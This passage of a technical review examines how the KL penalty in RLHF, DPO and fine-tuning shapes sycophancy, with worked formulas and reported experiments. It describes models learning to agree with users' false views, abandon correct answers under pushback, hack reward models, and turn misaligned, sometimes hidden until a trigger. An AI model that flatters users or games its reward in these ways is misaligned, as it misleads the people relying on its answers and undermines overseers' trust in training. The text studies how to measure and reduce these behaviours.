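$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(A, r) = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

Here $p$ is how often the reference model agrees, and $\Delta$ is the average reward of its agreeing responses minus that of its correcting ones. Agreement rises if $\Delta$ is positive and falls if it is negative, and $\beta$ determines how far.

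Suppose that the reference model agrees with a false view 30% of the time, and that rewards differ only between agreeing and correcting. The optimal policy then agrees this often:

| $\beta$ | Agreeing earns 0.2 more | Correcting earns 0.2 more |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.8% |

The penalty slows drift from the reference model whatever the reward favours. If the reward favours agreement, the penalty limits how much sycophancy training adds, but if the reward favours correction, it preserves sycophancy that training would otherwise have removed.

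The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the reference model almost never agrees with false views. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely protected, but this holds only while the penalty is strong. If agreeing earns 0.2 more reward, a model that initially agrees with false views 1% of the time reaches only 1.2% at $\beta = 1$, but 36% at $\beta = 0.05$.

Weakening the penalty can even change whether agreement rises or falls. Suppose that every agreeing response earns a reward of 1, while one in ten correcting responses earns 3 and the rest earn 0, for an average of 0.3. Agreement rises from 30% to 34% at $\beta = 2$ but falls to 7% at $\beta = 0.5$, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few very high rewards. The gap in average reward therefore reliably predicts the direction of the change only when the policy stays fairly close to the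 reference model.

### How raters create the reward gap

Reward models for RLHF learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. Shapira and colleagues prove that if this model fits the raters and data is unlimited, $\Delta$ equals the average log-odds that raters prefer agreeing responses to correcting ones.

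If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% to 45%, then $\Delta = \ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$, the gap in the table. In this idealized setting, that slight preference is enough to raise agreement from 30% to 96% at $\beta = 0.05$.

Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons without producing a positive gap. Suppose they prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds of agreement is −0.09. The learned reward therefore slightly favours correction, because the strong preference for correction in one pair outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the other nine.

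Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, because that person may share the mistake.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

One experiment tested this using factual questions from SycophancyEval, a test set for sycophancy, with added pressure from a user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer but admitted being unsure, while in others the user disputed the model's first answer and asked "Are you sure?" Neither message offers much evidence, so a model that can answer correctly without the pressure has little reason to give way.

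For each prompt, they generated 128 responses, half with an instruction to support the user and half with an instruction to be accurate. They scored the responses with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user disputed an answer.

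Some of this gap may come from tone. The two sets of instructions could produce different styles, and a reward model may give higher scores to encouraging or assertive wording whether or not the response agrees with the user. Some prompts also had no right answer, such as one where the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

In a second experiment, Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They sampled $N$ responses from a Llama-3 model after SFT and kept the one with the highest reward. Raising $N$ favours high-reward responses, much as lowering $\beta$ does. As $N$ grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts.

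The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses, so some match was expected. The experiment mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed responses carries over to another model's ordinary responses. A public version of the Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version, but its reward may have differed from those in the experiment. None of these tests varied $\beta$, so the predicted effect of the penalty's strength remains theoretical.

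### A penalty on agreement itself

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false view:

$$r_{\text{corr}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing and correcting responses. In the example where agreeing earns 0.2 more, $\lambda$ is 0.2 at every $\beta$, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 30%. They prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, this reward leads to the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum.

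The correction stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what the reference model already had. The paper doesn't test the correction in training, but it cites a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing among sampled responses.

A penalty for agreeing with users' false views is hard to apply correctly because the training program has to detect both when the model agrees and when the user's view is false. If it mistakes a true view for a false one, it will penalize agreement with a user who is right. A policy may also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

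### Training with and without a KL penalty

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) make a direct comparison in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They took Llama-2-7B after supervised fine-tuning, trained it further with a reward model based on human preferences, and measured how often the language model abandoned correct answers when users disagreed. The figures are averages over three runs.

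| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.2 | 41.3 |
| PPO | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 58.3 | 68.2 |
| Auditor-guided training | 38.4 | 77.2 |

The KL penalty prevented 39% of the increase in sycophancy and 24% of the gain in helpfulness. With the penalty, the model drifted in the same direction but less far, as the theory predicts for a reward that favours agreement. The comparison covers only one penalty setting, so it doesn't show how sycophancy varies with $\beta$.

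The last row shows the method Beigi and colleagues propose. They first train a model, the Hacker, to exploit the reward model, and a small network, the Auditor, to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. When they train the final model, they use a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 and multiply each reward by the square of the Auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuinely good. Correcting the reward brought sycophancy almost back to its starting level with no loss of helpfulness, which the KL penalty alone did not achieve.

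Sycophancy can also rise when training doesn't reward it. A model trained only to cheat on coding tests, with a KL coefficient of 0.1, was sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2%. The covariance formula can't predict this because it treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all prompts.

This test includes only mistaken objections, so a model could score well just by never changing its answer. A fuller comparison would involve training the same model at several values of $\beta$ and testing it with both mistaken objections and good evidence. If the penalty preserves judgement, the model should reject the mistaken objections but still change its answer when the evidence warrants it.

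### Adjusting the penalty during training

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, varies the strength of the penalty instead of fixing it. In DPO, $\beta$ appears inside the loss, where it scales the preference margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Chai's method adjusts it in two ways:

$$\beta_{\text{total}} = \beta_{\text{base}}(1 + 4\tilde H), \qquad \beta_{\text{base}} \leftarrow \beta_{\text{base}}\exp\!\left(0.01\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{avg}} - 0.04}{0.04}\right)$$

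The first rule raises $\beta$ for batches where the model's entropy, $\tilde H$, is high. The second works like the controller in early RLHF, but uses a running average of the KL divergence, with a target of 0.04.

Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 preference pairs and tested it on 200 prompts from Sycophancy-Eval. Two language models judged which of two responses was more truthful and less sycophantic. They preferred the adaptive version to one with a fixed $\beta$ in 75% of comparisons, to one with a scheduled $\beta$ in 76%, and to the original model in 77%.

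These results don't show how often any version gave way to a user, and the judges answered a single question that covered both truthfulness and sycophancy. The study used one random seed and only 120 training steps. A higher $\beta$ in DPO both strengthens the gradient when the model is unsure and holds the final policy closer to the reference, and the study can't separate these effects. The adaptive schedule looks promising, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether staying closer to the reference model reduces sycophancy.

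### Anchoring the model on selected examples

Sycophancy can also arise in supervised fine-tuning, without any reward. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too, in other math questions and, to a lesser extent, in questions about capital cities and medicine.

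They then tried to prevent this with a small set of examples in which the assistant corrects false claims about capital cities. In one approach, they mixed these examples into the training data. In another, they used the examples only for a KL penalty that kept the model's probabilities on them close to the original model's, so the model was still free to change on the math problems.

In this experiment and a second one, mixing in the protective examples did not protect the model enough. Giving them more weight could protect it, but reduced performance on the main task. The KL penalty made better use of the same data, but in the sycophancy experiment gradient projection gave the best result. This method removes the part of each update that would affect the loss on the protective examples. The confidence intervals were wide even with six runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

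The second experiment gave more consistent results. Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which also makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Mixing in about 300 examples of good behaviour made its answers on those subjects slightly worse, while a KL penalty on the same examples gave one of the two best trade-offs. This is probably because ordinary training on an example teaches the model only that response, while the penalty preserves the original model's whole distribution at each token.

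The penalty may not protect far beyond the examples it covers. For the divisor problems, only protective examples about divisors prevented sycophancy. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that mixing in harmless data can leave misalignment hidden until a particular context triggers it. That evidence doesn't cover the KL penalty, so tests of the penalty should also look for hidden triggers.

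### What a stronger penalty costs

The clearest figures on the downside of a stronger penalty come from a study of a different behaviour. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, told a Qwen2.5-7B model to be malicious and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on only those sequences, and the copy began to give misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

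They added a KL penalty to the fine-tuning loss at five strengths. Accuracy here refers to the number task.

| KL coefficient | Misaligned responses (%) | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 26.3 | 0.992 |
| 1 | 20.1 | 0.964 |
| 1.5 | 13.6 | 0.934 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 0.911 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.876 |

Raising the coefficient from 0.5 to 5 cut misaligned responses from 26% to 4% and lowered accuracy from 0.99 to 0.88. The misalignment rate is based on responses to eight open-ended questions and doesn't measure deference to users. The coefficient multiplies a penalty in supervised training, so its values aren't comparable with values of $\beta$ in RL.

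The trade-off arises because a KL penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues compared it with a penalty that applies only when the model moves outside a set range along a single direction linked to malicious behaviour. This narrower penalty reduced misaligned responses to 6.5% and left accuracy at 0.999. Like the proposed penalty on agreement, it interferes little with other learning because it targets one behaviour, but developers have to know in advance which behaviour to target.

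### Does training for sycophancy damage calibration?

A model that learns to agree with false claims might also become less calibrated on questions where no user expresses a view. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* tested this with three versions of Qwen3-8B: the original, one fine-tuned on correct trivia answers, and one trained with GRPO to agree with planted wrong answers. For the third version, the reward was 1 for agreeing, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting the user, with up to 0.5 extra for confident wording. Training ran for 750 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.1.

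All three then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The study measured token confidence, using the probabilities of the letters A to D.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6 | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9 | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| Trained to agree | 54.9 | 0.103 | 0.042 |

The sycophantic version's ECE was 0.006 higher than the original's (p = 0.38) and, before rounding, 0.005 higher than that of the version trained on correct answers (p = 0.41). Neither difference is statistically significant.

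The recalibration used matrix scaling, which adjusts all four log probabilities together instead of dividing them by one temperature. It was fitted on 200 questions and tested on the other 800. The results don't support the paper's description of the remaining gap between 0.042 and 0.037 as lasting damage from the sycophantic reward, because the recalibrated sycophantic version also had a lower ECE than the recalibrated original.

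The training may have been too weak to test the idea. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and the study suggests that this resistance limited the effect. The KL penalty is unlikely to have limited it much. Agreeing with the user earned 2 points more than contradicting them, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy would multiply the odds of agreement by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, before any rescaling by GRPO. The study had no run without the penalty, so it can't show whether the penalty protected calibration.
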